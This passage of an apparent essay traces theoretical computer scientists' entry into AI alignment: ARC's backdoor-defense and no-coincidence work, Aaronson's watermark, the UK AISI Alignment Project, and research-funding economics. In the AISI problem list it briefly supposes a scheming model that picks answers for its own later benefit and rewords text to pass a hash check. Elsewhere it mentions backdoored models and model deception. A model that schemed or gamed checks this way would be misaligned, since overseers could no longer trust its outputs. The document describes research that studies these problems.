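In 1981 nobody was training AI systems that could argue in ordinary language, and hardly anyone was working on alignment, so the 37-year delay doesn't mean that alignment researchers overlooked the theory. The 29-month delay for backdoors is also misleading, because it includes the time ARC needed to prove its own theorems. Christiano did his part of the work before April 2024, within two years of the cryptographers' paper. Aaronson was listing backdoors as an alignment topic in 2023, so the safety community had heard of the result by then.

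ARC posted the first version of *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* on 4 September 2024 and revised it on 18 November. In the revision, ARC's researchers compare their assumptions with those of the backdoor-removal paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, which had appeared earlier that month. The defender in that paper has only black-box access and must produce an answer that is accurate on average, while ARC's defender can read the whole function and only has to recognise the trigger. Such a quick and detailed comparison suggests that the two groups were by then following each other's work.

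Much of the exchange depended on people who knew both fields. Christiano had trained as a theorist. Barak commented on ARC's post about deceptive alignment, and Irving commented on drafts of the paper. Edelman worked on both *Watermarks in the Sand* and the research agenda that cited it. PAC verification had no comparable advocate among alignment researchers, which may help explain why the debate papers left it out.

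Ideas have since moved from alignment research into theoretical computer science. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* appeared at a theory conference. When Kaneko asked in 2026 whether poisoned data could hide a cryptographic trigger, the closest earlier theory was ARC's.

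## What came of recruiting theorists and of handing them alignment problems?

Safety organisations have hired theorists and published problems for theorists elsewhere to solve. The record covers only a few years and few people. Hiring led to the result with the most practical use, Aaronson's watermark, though other researchers were about to invent similar ones. Published problems have led to theorems more central to alignment, but so far mainly other theorists have used them. Nobody has reported any result from approaching famous mathematicians.

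### Two theorists at OpenAI

Aaronson stayed at OpenAI for two years, twice as long as he had planned. When he announced the move, he said he would work mostly from Texas, keep 30% of his time for the quantum computing centre he ran there, and return to quantum research afterwards. He had just spent a week meeting safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and found that they had higher hopes for complexity theory than he did. They wanted to know whether theorems like IP = PSPACE could help people verify what a powerful AI was doing, and his short answer was "maybe, on some level".

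He also wrote that he couldn't disprove the suspicion that OpenAI had hired him for show, and that people would have to judge him by his work. His main product there was the watermark, which OpenAI didn't deploy. In late 2025 he still only hoped to do something with the verification theorems that had most excited his recruiters.

Since leaving OpenAI, Aaronson has had a grant to build a research group in Austin, which Good Ventures lists as $1,650,000 over three years for work on AI safety and computational complexity. In October 2025 he described the results so far at a conference of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). He said that progress in alignment had been amazing but almost entirely empirical, and that methods that merely happen to work may stop working against a superintelligence. He offered "a collection of vignettes" rather than a systematic answer, each about a problem where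 theory had helped or plausibly could.

The best-known recruit was looking for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, but his group was also short of problems. He therefore offered to run "a sort of theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers, including those who had recruited him. Anyone with a theoretical problem that came out of alignment could email it to him, and might be invited to present it to the group.

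By contrast, nobody had to persuade Paul Christiano to work on AI safety. He worked on it part-time during his doctorate in quantum computing, then left that field and helped start OpenAI's safety group. His work there included debate and iterated amplification, the latter a proposal to train a model to imitate a person who has help from copies of the model. In 2022 Aaronson named Christiano's work as one reason he had become more optimistic about alignment.

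Of the two, Christiano has had more influence on alignment research. But he chose the subject himself and had been thinking about it for years, so his case is weak evidence of what an organisation gets when it persuades an established theorist to switch. A third theorist, Boaz Barak, has divided his time between OpenAI and Harvard.

### What ARC wanted from theorists

Soon after founding ARC, Christiano was asked which parts of theoretical computer science would be most useful for alignment, and he picked learning theory. He thought designing and analysing algorithms was also good practice, particularly when the work starts from a vague idea that needs a definition, and he named cryptography, algorithmic game theory and online algorithms (which must act before they have seen all their input) as examples. But he expected much less benefit per hour from these. He seems to have valued cryptography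 mostly as training in formalising problems.

By 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in its research, and it advertised for people who could solve them. It wanted a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, but did not require experience in alignment. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematical and computing puzzles, had a short phone call and then spent a day at the office. Most salaries were between $150,000 and $400,000. Some recruits would start as visitors for one to three months, and ARC expected to ask about half of them to stay.

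The recruitment was on a very small scale. The theory team had three permanent members, including Christiano, and up to three temporary ones. It paused hiring in January 2024. In late 2025 it was again looking for visitors, mainly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, this time for ten weeks.

The same advertisement shows why ARC didn't simply publish its problems and wait. It linked to a few purely mathematical problems about matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers so that the whole table has some required property. ARC thought these would suit a prize, but warned that they were unusually self-contained, well-posed and difficult. Much of its other work was still partly informal, so an outsider would have had to help define the problem before solving it.

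### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's most ambitious attempt to give theorists a fully formulated problem is the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

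The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain neural networks. A trained network does far better on its training data than a random one, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing about its structure explained it. ARC's researchers believe that a structural explanation always exists, though people may not be able to understand it. Other researchers disagreed, but the claim was so vague that it was hard to argue about. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC turned it into a statement that is either true or false.

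The statement concerns reversible circuits, whose input you can always recover from their output. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns strings of $3n$ bits into strings of $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of the strings, the probability of this would be about

$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

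For $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. You would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about $10^{-445}$. Yet some circuits have no such outputs for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the ten final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectures that there is always a reason, and that somebody could write it down briefly. More exactly, it conjectures that there is an efficient checker $V$, which reads a circuit and a short hint $\pi$, such that:

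- for every circuit with the property, some hint makes the checker accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

The hint can fall short of a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Only $2^n$ scrambled inputs then matter, so the chance that the circuit has the property is about $1/e$, or 37%. Pointing out the unchanged bits should be enough for the checker to accept, even though the circuit may well lack the property. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument.

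ARC reached this version after several attempts. It first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. But deep random ordinary circuits often give the same output whatever the input, so there is no coincidence to explain. The checker could also have done well without a hint, by trying a few random inputs. ARC next considered circuits with $2n$ input bits that never output $n$ zeros, which defeated random testing but still relied on ordinary circuits. As far as ARC knows, reversible circuits solved both problems.

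ARC also made a case for the conjecture in theorists' own terms. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every problem with short proofs for all its "yes" answers also has them for all its "no" answers. Most theorists don't believe that claim. ARC considers its weaker version natural and, as far as it knows, new.

Aaronson prefers a version about neural networks. Suppose a network $C$ reads $2n$ bits and outputs $n$ numbers, and you have its weights. You want to tell two cases apart:

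- **Random.** Somebody drew all the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution.
- **Never all negative.** For every possible input, at least one of the output numbers is positive.

An all-negative output stands for disaster, such as a decision to kill everyone. If you know an input that causes this output, you can easily prove that the network is capable of disaster, since anyone can run the network on that input. Christiano conjectured that when no input causes it, there is also short evidence that shows this with, say, 99% confidence.

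Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that a network that avoids disaster on every input will by default do so for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason", which no short hint could convey. But he likes that the question has an answer, and that either answer would reveal something about how much people can learn from a network's weights. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, argue that a working checker would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, they think, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models. That last step is uncertain, because training might produce networks that are easier or harder to explain than the conjecture's circuits.

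ARC says that a refutation of the conjecture might lead it to give up its belief that networks are explainable and change its research direction. But theorists may never settle the conjecture. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that refuting it would prove that P ≠ NP, and suggests that the conjecture is probably false but that this will be hard to show.

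The post also includes a small theorem showing that, given an extra assumption, the checker can be made to reject as large a share as you like of the circuits that lack the property, though its running time might grow very quickly. Theorists could also make progress by, for instance, refuting the conjecture under a standard hardness assumption or finding a checker that seems to work.

### Which random networks pose the question?

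ARC used reversible circuits because random neural networks were difficult to analyse. John Dunbar, an undergraduate at the University of Texas, worked with Aaronson on analysing these networks. They asked when a random network gives nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs, as a random function would. The answer depends on the activation function $\sigma$, the rule that each artificial neuron applies to the number it receives.

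Suppose two inputs produce signals with correlation $k$ at one layer of a very wide network. Dunbar and Aaronson write the activation function as a sum of standard polynomials, called Hermite polynomials, with coefficients $a_0, a_1, a_2$ and so on. With suitably scaled weights, the correlation at the next layer is

$$\mathcal C(k)=\frac{a_0^2+a_1^2\,k+2\,a_2^2\,k^2+6\,a_3^2\,k^3+\cdots}{a_0^2+a_1^2+2\,a_2^2+6\,a_3^2+\cdots}.$$

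The coefficient $a_0$ is the average output of the activation function when its input is a standard Gaussian random number. If $a_0$ isn't zero, then $\mathcal C(0)$ is positive, so even unrelated signals become correlated at the next layer. If $a_0$ is zero and the function isn't a straight line, the correlation shrinks towards zero as the signals pass through more layers. The theorem is therefore that outputs become nearly independent exactly when

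$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}[\sigma(z)]=0.$$

ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is positive. Two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have correlations of about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after the next three applications of ReLU, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. A deep random network that uses ReLU therefore gives nearly the same output for every input. That output almost certainly has a positive entry, in which case there will usually be no input that makes the network's output all negative, and this absence is not an outrageous coincidence that needs explaining.

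Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, from ReLU fixes this. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to about 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. Tanh needs no adjustment because its positive and negative values cancel out.

This result identifies networks for which Christiano's question makes sense, but it doesn't answer the question. The networks are still unlike real ones because their weights are untrained and, for most activation functions, their width has to grow exponentially with their depth. The calculation also ignores some small effects. The paper lists Aaronson's grant as its funding, which makes its result one of the few theorems traceable directly to money meant for alignment theory.

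### A short digest of training

Another of Aaronson's vignettes began with a question from Eric Neyman of ARC. ARC's work on backdoors had suggested that it helps an inspector to know how a model was built, and Neyman asked how much of that knowledge the inspector needs to keep. The full record of a training run is enormous, but a short summary might be just as useful.

In the abstract version, an efficient function $f$ turns a long string $x$ (the training data and random choices), which might have $n^2$ bits, into a much shorter string $f(x)$ of $n$ bits (the trained model). Some facts about the model depend only on $f(x)$ but may be quick to compute only if you also have $x$. Neyman asked whether there is always a digest $g(x)$, not much longer than the model and quick to produce, that makes these facts quick to compute.

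Aaronson came up with a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. For example, let $N=33=3\times11$ and $x=47$, and let the "model" be the remainder when you divide $2^{47}$ by 33, which is 29. Suppose someone then asks for the remainder of $5^{47}$. The remainders of powers of 2 and 5 repeat every $(3-1)\times(11-1)=20$ steps, so you only need to remember that 47 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 20. The 7 works as a digest because the remainder of $5^7$ gives the answer, 14.

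If $N$ is the product of two huge primes and you know only $N$, finding the number that plays the role of 20 is as hard as factoring $N$. A short digest therefore exists, but nobody knows an efficient way to produce it or any other digest that would do the same job. The example isn't a proof, and a quantum computer could factor $N$. But it does show how quickly a theorist can engage with an alignment problem once it is stated without mentioning alignment, since Aaronson had only recently learned of the question when he gave his talk.

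### The Alignment Project

The largest attempt to hand alignment problems to outsiders is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The Alignment Project says in its research agenda that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates. In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI welcomed researchers who "may have never considered this topic before".

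Complexity theory is one of these areas. The problems that The Alignment Project listed for it vary a good deal in how ready they are:

- **Exponential time in debate.** The proof behind prover-estimator debate constructs one of the debaters with a procedure that takes exponential time. AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable, and asks for a proof or a counterexample.
- **Partly understood models.** Researchers might one day understand a model as a small circuit that calls on components they don't understand. Most encryption needs large circuits, so would backdoors still be hard to detect in such a model?
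- **Independent evidence.** An AI might support a claim with ten pieces of evidence that all come from one source. How can a judge tell, and how much independence do the theorems about debate really need?
- **Harmful choices among good answers.** Many requests have several acceptable answers, and a scheming model could choose the ones that help it later. People could demand an answer with a particular hash (a short fingerprint of the text), but the model could keep rewording its preferred answer until the hash matched. How can they restrict the choices that matter?

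A complexity theorist could start work on the debate problem immediately, but the last problem requires somebody to define which choices matter first. AISI also asks for a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture, though ARC itself expects that proving it is impossible.

AISI also tried to meet potential recruits in person. In August 2025, Irving invited users of the proof assistant Lean to a conference in London from 29 to 31 October (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He said a core aim of the fund and the conference was to get more experts in complexity theory, other theory and software verification working on safety, including people new to the subject. The first reply was "Curious. Why complexity theory?", and Irving answered with links to the agenda.

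UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. By then the fund had grown to £27 million (about £450,000 per project), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced the grants on 20 February 2026, the winners came from eight countries.

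It is less clear how many of them are theorists of the kind this history is about. AISI describes the winners' fields as mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more. It chose three projects to show the range:

- Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is building an AI that separates fact from opinion and has one component check another's hypotheses.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying incentives, and what an AI system should remember or forget.
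- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

None of these is mainly cryptography or complexity theory. The clearest result from those fields is Chen, Kalai and Xi's single-prover alternative to debate, which the fund supported. It addresses the question Irving and Marshall posed in 2025.

AISI also recruited theorists as advisers, which takes much less of their time than research. The fund's advisers include Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University. Both praise its emphasis on provable guarantees in statements published by UK AISI.

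The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026, AISI planned to open a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving had also decided to leave, and said in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit alignment organisation there.

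People from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded Sequent in June 2026. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, it hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within about two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million. Its planned topics include scalable oversight, learning theory and heuristic arguments. Some of the people who had been posing problems to outsiders decided to build a large team of their own, although Sequent also plans to work with other organisations.

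### Asking Terence Tao

People in the safety community have long wondered whether to ask the world's best mathematicians for help. They most often mention Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. In June 2022 a user called P. posted a draft email to Tao on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, and gave readers until 23 June to explain why he shouldn't send it.

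According to the draft addressed to Tao, two leaders in AI wanted him to work on alignment. One was Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind and had talked on a podcast about assembling a team that included Tao once human-level AI was near. The other was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that his institute would certainly pay Tao if he showed up wanting to work on it. But Yudkowsky's advisers had told him that money can't make people at that level work on problems that don't interest them. He added that his side had already "extensively verified" that money doesn't work particularly well on university professors.

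Most of the replies were about the email. One reader thought it was pushy and should have given Tao technical arguments that might make him curious, rather than appealing to important people's opinions. Another asked P. to imagine getting a message from a stranger who wanted him to work on deflecting meteorites. Several worried that clumsy approaches would use up the patience of Tao and people like him. Someone suggested looking for brilliant young researchers who were less famous and less busy.

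A reader with a background in mathematics disputed the claim about money, citing Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions and had left MIT for a hedge fund, and Huawei, which had recruited four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. These cases show that top mathematicians sometimes change employers, possibly for money, but not that they would make progress on a problem nobody has defined. Another reader proposed paying 100 leading mathematicians and machine learning researchers $1 million each to spend a year on alignment, with a $100 million prize for a solution.

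P. dropped the plan to write to Tao after hearing that someone with a much better chance of success would contact him soon. When a reader later asked what had happened, nobody reported a result. The discussion therefore provides no evidence about whether a good approach would work, though Tao may have replied or a private conversation may have taken place.

By 2026 at least some people in this community had changed their priority. *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a LessWrong post from that year, led to a discussion of the many academics thinking of joining frontier AI laboratories. Recruiting mathematicians to alignment was described there as a "stretch goal", and persuading some of them not to join a laboratory seemed much easier.

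### People and problems compared

| Attempt | When | Theory produced | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hires Aaronson | 2022, for two years | A watermark with a mathematical guarantee | OpenAI didn't deploy it; Google uses a very similar method |
| Open Philanthropy funds his group | $1.65 million over three years | Theorem on random networks, October 2025 | Prepares the no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks |
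| ARC publishes the conjecture | 2025 | The same theorem, and the amplification result | Mainly further theory |
| Irving and Marshall publish a question about debate | 2025 | Protocols with a single prover, July 2026 | A possible alternative to debate |
| LessWrong users discuss approaching Tao | 2022 | None reported | None reported |

Recruiting theorists and publishing problems for them produced results at roughly similar speeds. Aaronson had his watermark within months of joining OpenAI, and the published problems led to theorems within about a year. Posing a problem costs more than it appears to, because somebody has to find the problem first. ARC's conjecture went through several failed versions, and ARC paid the people who worked on it.

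The theorem on random networks appears twice in the table because it belongs to both approaches. Christiano, a theorist who had moved into alignment, raised the question. Neyman published a precise version, Aaronson's grant paid for the work, and Dunbar, then an undergraduate, did much of it with Aaronson. Without people who already knew both fields, there would have been no problem to hand over and perhaps nobody to work on it.

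Nobody chose the recruits at random. In the LessWrong discussion, the reader with a mathematical background had recommended Aaronson as a better prospect than Tao. Aaronson had already said he might be interested, knew the arguments about AI risk, was comfortable with the people who made them, and worked in a more relevant field. He announced his move to OpenAI while the discussion was still under way. He had also taught Christiano and is a friend of Neyman's. A theorist with none of these advantages might have taken longer to find a problem, or never accepted the job.

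The same bias affects published problems. There is usually a paper when a theorist proves a theorem, but no record when one reads AISI's list, finds nothing appealing and goes back to her own work. The 800 applications show that many researchers will consider alignment when there is funding for it. Most of the projects began in 2026, so it is too early to judge them by their theorems.

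## Can researchers be steered to chosen problems, and does it still matter when AI proves theorems?

A funder who wants more theorists to work on alignment can offer money for that topic, or pay good researchers and let them choose their own problems. Economists have studied both approaches, though mainly among biomedical scientists, whose grants are unusually well documented.

### The price of a new topic

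The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose any topic. It also sets aside money for subjects it has chosen, such as new tools for studying the microbes in the human body, and publishes requests for applications on them. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change the direction of their research.

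Awards made through these requests are larger than ordinary NIH grants, and applicants are more likely to win them. If changing topic were easy, scientists from other areas would keep applying until the extra competition cancelled out this advantage. The advantage persists, and Myers treats it as a measure of how hard it is to change topic. He used software to compare each scientist's earlier papers with the text of each request, then estimated how similarity and money affected the decision to apply. He also accounted for competition, because more money attracts rivals, which deters some scientists, and a simpler analysis would therefore understate how much money influences them.

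Myers finds that making a scientist's next project one standard deviation less similar to her past work takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), quoting the abstract of an early draft, puts this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change. In an appendix, Myers imagines a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and could next test a vaccine in monkeys against either dengue or a relative of HIV. Those two options differ in similarity to her past work by roughly one standard deviation.

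Whether researchers apply for funding depends much more on how close the topic is to their past work than on the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding request affects applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

It is less clear whether the change lasts. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, read the working paper as finding that many scientists went back to their old interests when the grant ended. But Myers answers "yes" to whether redirections persist in his 2024 teaching slides, *The Economics of Science*. His own later summary is probably the better guide. The published paper also suggests that targeted grants can be worth their extra cost, because more productive scientists apply for them.

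These estimates could overstate the price of steering scientists to an average topic. NIH staff told Myers that they use the requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the topics may be ones that scientists already disliked. The data also cover fairly small moves within biomedicine, and a move from quantum computing to alignment is much larger.

### Researchers without laboratories

Myers divides the barriers to changing topic into two kinds. One is laboratory equipment, a single piece of which often costs more than $100,000. The other is intangible, and includes specialised knowledge and a preference for some kinds of work over others. Theorists need little equipment, so the fourfold figure can't be assumed to apply directly to them.

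The best evidence on the second cost comes from mathematicians. George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared Fields Medal winners with contenders who had won only other major prizes. The two groups had similar careers until the year of the medal. Afterwards the winners published 24% fewer papers a year, according to Pew Research Center (2013). NBER's *Prizes and Productivity* (2014) attributes about half of this fall to the winners' greater willingness to try unfamiliar topics, where each paper takes longer to prepare. Mathematicians need almost no equipment, so they presumably spent most of that extra time learning.

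Fields medallists are an unrepresentative sample, and they changed topic because they wanted to. Someone who moves only for the money might learn more slowly or give up sooner. Still, the study makes it unlikely that theorists can change topic without a setback, even though they work with pen and paper. It also fits the recruitment record in alignment, where most of the theorists who moved successfully already knew the subject and the people in it.

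If similarity matters this much, a funder may do better to rewrite the problem than to have researchers learn a new field. Neyman's abstract version of his question about training records is an example of such a rewrite. Rewriting takes a skilled person's time, but it may cost far less than paying every reader of the original to learn the field.

### Paying for people

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, is the best-known study of the other approach. It compared two groups of American life scientists. The first group was 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity. HHMI funds its investigators for five years at a time, encourages them to take risks, is fairly lenient at the first review and gives those it drops time to find other funding. The comparison group had won prestigious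 prizes early in their careers but relied on ordinary NIH grants, which were shorter and tied to a specified project.

After weighting the groups to make their earlier records similar, the three economists estimated that HHMI's support raised the number of papers a scientist published by about 39% and nearly doubled the number that reached the top 1% for citations. HHMI investigators also produced about a third more papers that drew fewer citations than anything they had published before their appointment. The increase in these less-cited papers is hard to explain if HHMI merely picked people who were about to become stars. It looks more like the result of taking bigger risks.

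The blog Nintil calls the reported effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and notes that Azoulay himself isn't sure the model can be scaled up beyond a narrow elite. HHMI could also have chosen people for promise that doesn't show in publication records. Its investigators got more money as well as more freedom, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

The lesson about freedom probably applies to theorists better than Myers's price does, since a hard proof can easily take longer than a grant and may fail altogether. Many of the cryptographers behind the backdoor and watermarking papers already had funding that let them choose their topics. But the HHMI study measured whether scientists with this freedom do more influential work, not whether they do the work a funder wants. HHMI's investigators moved into new areas of their own choosing.

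### Differential privacy

Theorists have sometimes entered an applied field without a funder steering them there, and differential privacy is probably the most successful recent example. Statistical agencies have to publish useful facts about a population without revealing anyone's answers. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a published table should ideally reveal nothing about a person that a reader couldn't have learned without it. Useful statistics can't meet this standard. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, readers learn something about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study.

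In the early 2000s, theorists began to study the problem in terms of an adversary. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if a database answers enough questions too accurately, an attacker can reconstruct almost all of it. Cynthia Dwork then proved that Dalenius's goal was unachievable in general. At the 2006 Theory of Cryptography Conference, Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith presented a replacement that compares what happens if you answer the survey with what happens if you don't.

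Let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be a randomised procedure that publishes statistics. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible publications,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so taking part can make any published result at most 10.5% more likely. Anything that happens to you because of the publication would have been almost as likely if you had not taken part.

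For a count, such as the number of people in a town who have diabetes, the agency can meet the definition simply by adding random noise, chosen so that the probability of publishing $z$ when the true count is $c$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|z-c|}$. The proof is essentially that one person can change $c$ by at most 1, which changes the exponent by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the published count is wrong by about 10 on average.

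The definition gave agencies a predictable way to add up privacy losses, which they had lacked. Ten such counts have a combined $\varepsilon$ of at most 1, so an agency can set a total and divide it among its tables. The definition also let agencies publish their methods. The US Census Bureau had protected earlier censuses partly by swapping similar households between neighbourhoods, and had to keep the details secret. With differential privacy, researchers can know exactly how the noise was made and allow for it in their calculations.

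The Bureau used a version of differential privacy in 2008 for a map of where people live and work, and Google and Apple later used it to collect data from browsers and phones. Bureau researchers then attacked the 2010 census, using its published tables to reconstruct a record for every resident. They got the neighbourhood block, sex, age, race and ethnicity exactly right for 46% of residents. By matching the records to commercial data, they could correctly name about 52 million people. The Bureau decided to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy, and released the first detailed results in August 2021, 15 years after differential privacy was defined.

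Many users objected. Noise that hardly affects a city's figures can ruin those for a block of 20 people or a small tribal area. Demographers led by Steven Ruggles argued that the new standard went well beyond what the law required, and that chance alone could explain much of the Bureau's success in reconstructing records. Other researchers warned that the noise would make it harder to draw electoral districts of equal population. Alabama sued, but a federal court refused to block the method.

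The Bureau responded by adding less noise. The total $\varepsilon$ for the redistricting data was 19.61, which gives a worst-case limit of $e^{19.61}$, or about 330 million, over all the tables together. Though this limit exaggerates the danger to a typical person, it is far above 10.5%. Theorists had shown how to trade accuracy for privacy, but they couldn't say how much of each the country should have.

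No single funder planned this. Microsoft employed Dwork and McSherry, while Nissim and Smith worked at research institutions in Israel. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation supported much of the later academic work. The Census Bureau paid for research on how to use the definition once it existed, and taxpayers paid for the 2020 system. The economist John Abowd, who had worked on the 2008 map, became the Bureau's chief scientist and pushed for the change.

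This precedent encourages anyone who hopes theorists will find alignment problems on their own, but the analogy is limited. Privacy had an obvious adversary, decades of failed attempts to learn from, and an agency with a legal duty to solve the problem, and a 15-year delay did little harm. Differential privacy is also only one success, and many definitions from the same conferences never reached users.

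### Proofs without provers

The 2006 paper also illustrates that the hard part of theoretical work was reaching the definition, which took theorists years. The proof about noisy counts takes only a few lines. If AI can now supply much longer proofs, a funder has to ask what it would recruit theorists to do.

An internal version of Claude discovered the algorithm behind the October 2026 refutation of the 3SUM and shortest-path assumptions. Theorists had already shown how to turn both problems into multiplying two large tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. The best general method, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, computes every entry. Claude found a way to skip the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries.

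Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with a different algebraic identity and failed, so the model did more than fill in routine details that experts had been too busy to complete. It also checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean. The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring overheads.

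People supplied almost everything around the algorithm. They had chosen 3SUM and shortest paths as the foundation for a theory, stated precisely what would count as beating them, and spent about 30 years proving connections to other problems. Those connections had served mainly as evidence that the other problems were hard. After October, the same connections turned one new algorithm into faster algorithms for many tasks, including a standard way of comparing RNA structures. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result. Six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues gave a different algorithm for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (2026). It takes about five pages and doesn't use matrix multiplication.

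Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, including some theoretical computer scientists. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through email lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer.

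This could make recruiting easier. A doctoral student with poor academic prospects gives up less by moving and has less specialised knowledge to abandon, so the cost should be lower than the one Myers measured among established scientists. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became worried enough about existential risk and believed they could make a difference. Another pointed out that a university might prefer giving a professor $2,000 of computing credit to paying $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher. If universities reason this way, alignment funders will have less competition for young theorists, but these funders can also buy computing credit and will want to know what a theorist adds.

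### Are good problems still scarce?

A natural answer is that proofs are becoming easier to produce, while skill in choosing and formulating problems remains scarce. On this view, a funder should pay theorists to turn vague worries into precise questions instead of proving things. Alignment badly needs this work because it still has no agreed definition.

Some direct evidence supports this. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. AI made great progress in mathematics during these months, but that progress doesn't seem to have improved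 the models' judgement of safety research.

The test has only 92 pairs, however, and someone flipping a coin for each would score at least 60% about one time in 25. It is therefore hard to say whether the best model had any skill, and a score slightly below chance may be bad luck. The 77% figure means people often disagreed with the experts too. Choosing between two finished proposals is also a different skill from inventing a good question.

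The strongest case against the inference is that proving and formulating aren't separate activities. Theorists abandoned Dalenius's ideal because a theorem ruled it out, and Dinur and Nissim's attack showed how much noise any replacement would need. ARC likewise dropped early versions of its no-coincidence conjecture after noticing mathematical flaws. A model that could find such flaws in an afternoon would let one person try dozens of definitions in the time a few used to take, so faster proving would also speed up formulation.

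AI agents have also begun to outdo people at choosing what to try. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Devising a method requires guessing well which approach is promising, which is close to what people mean by research taste. If agents can do that for sycophancy, they may soon be able to do it for definitions.

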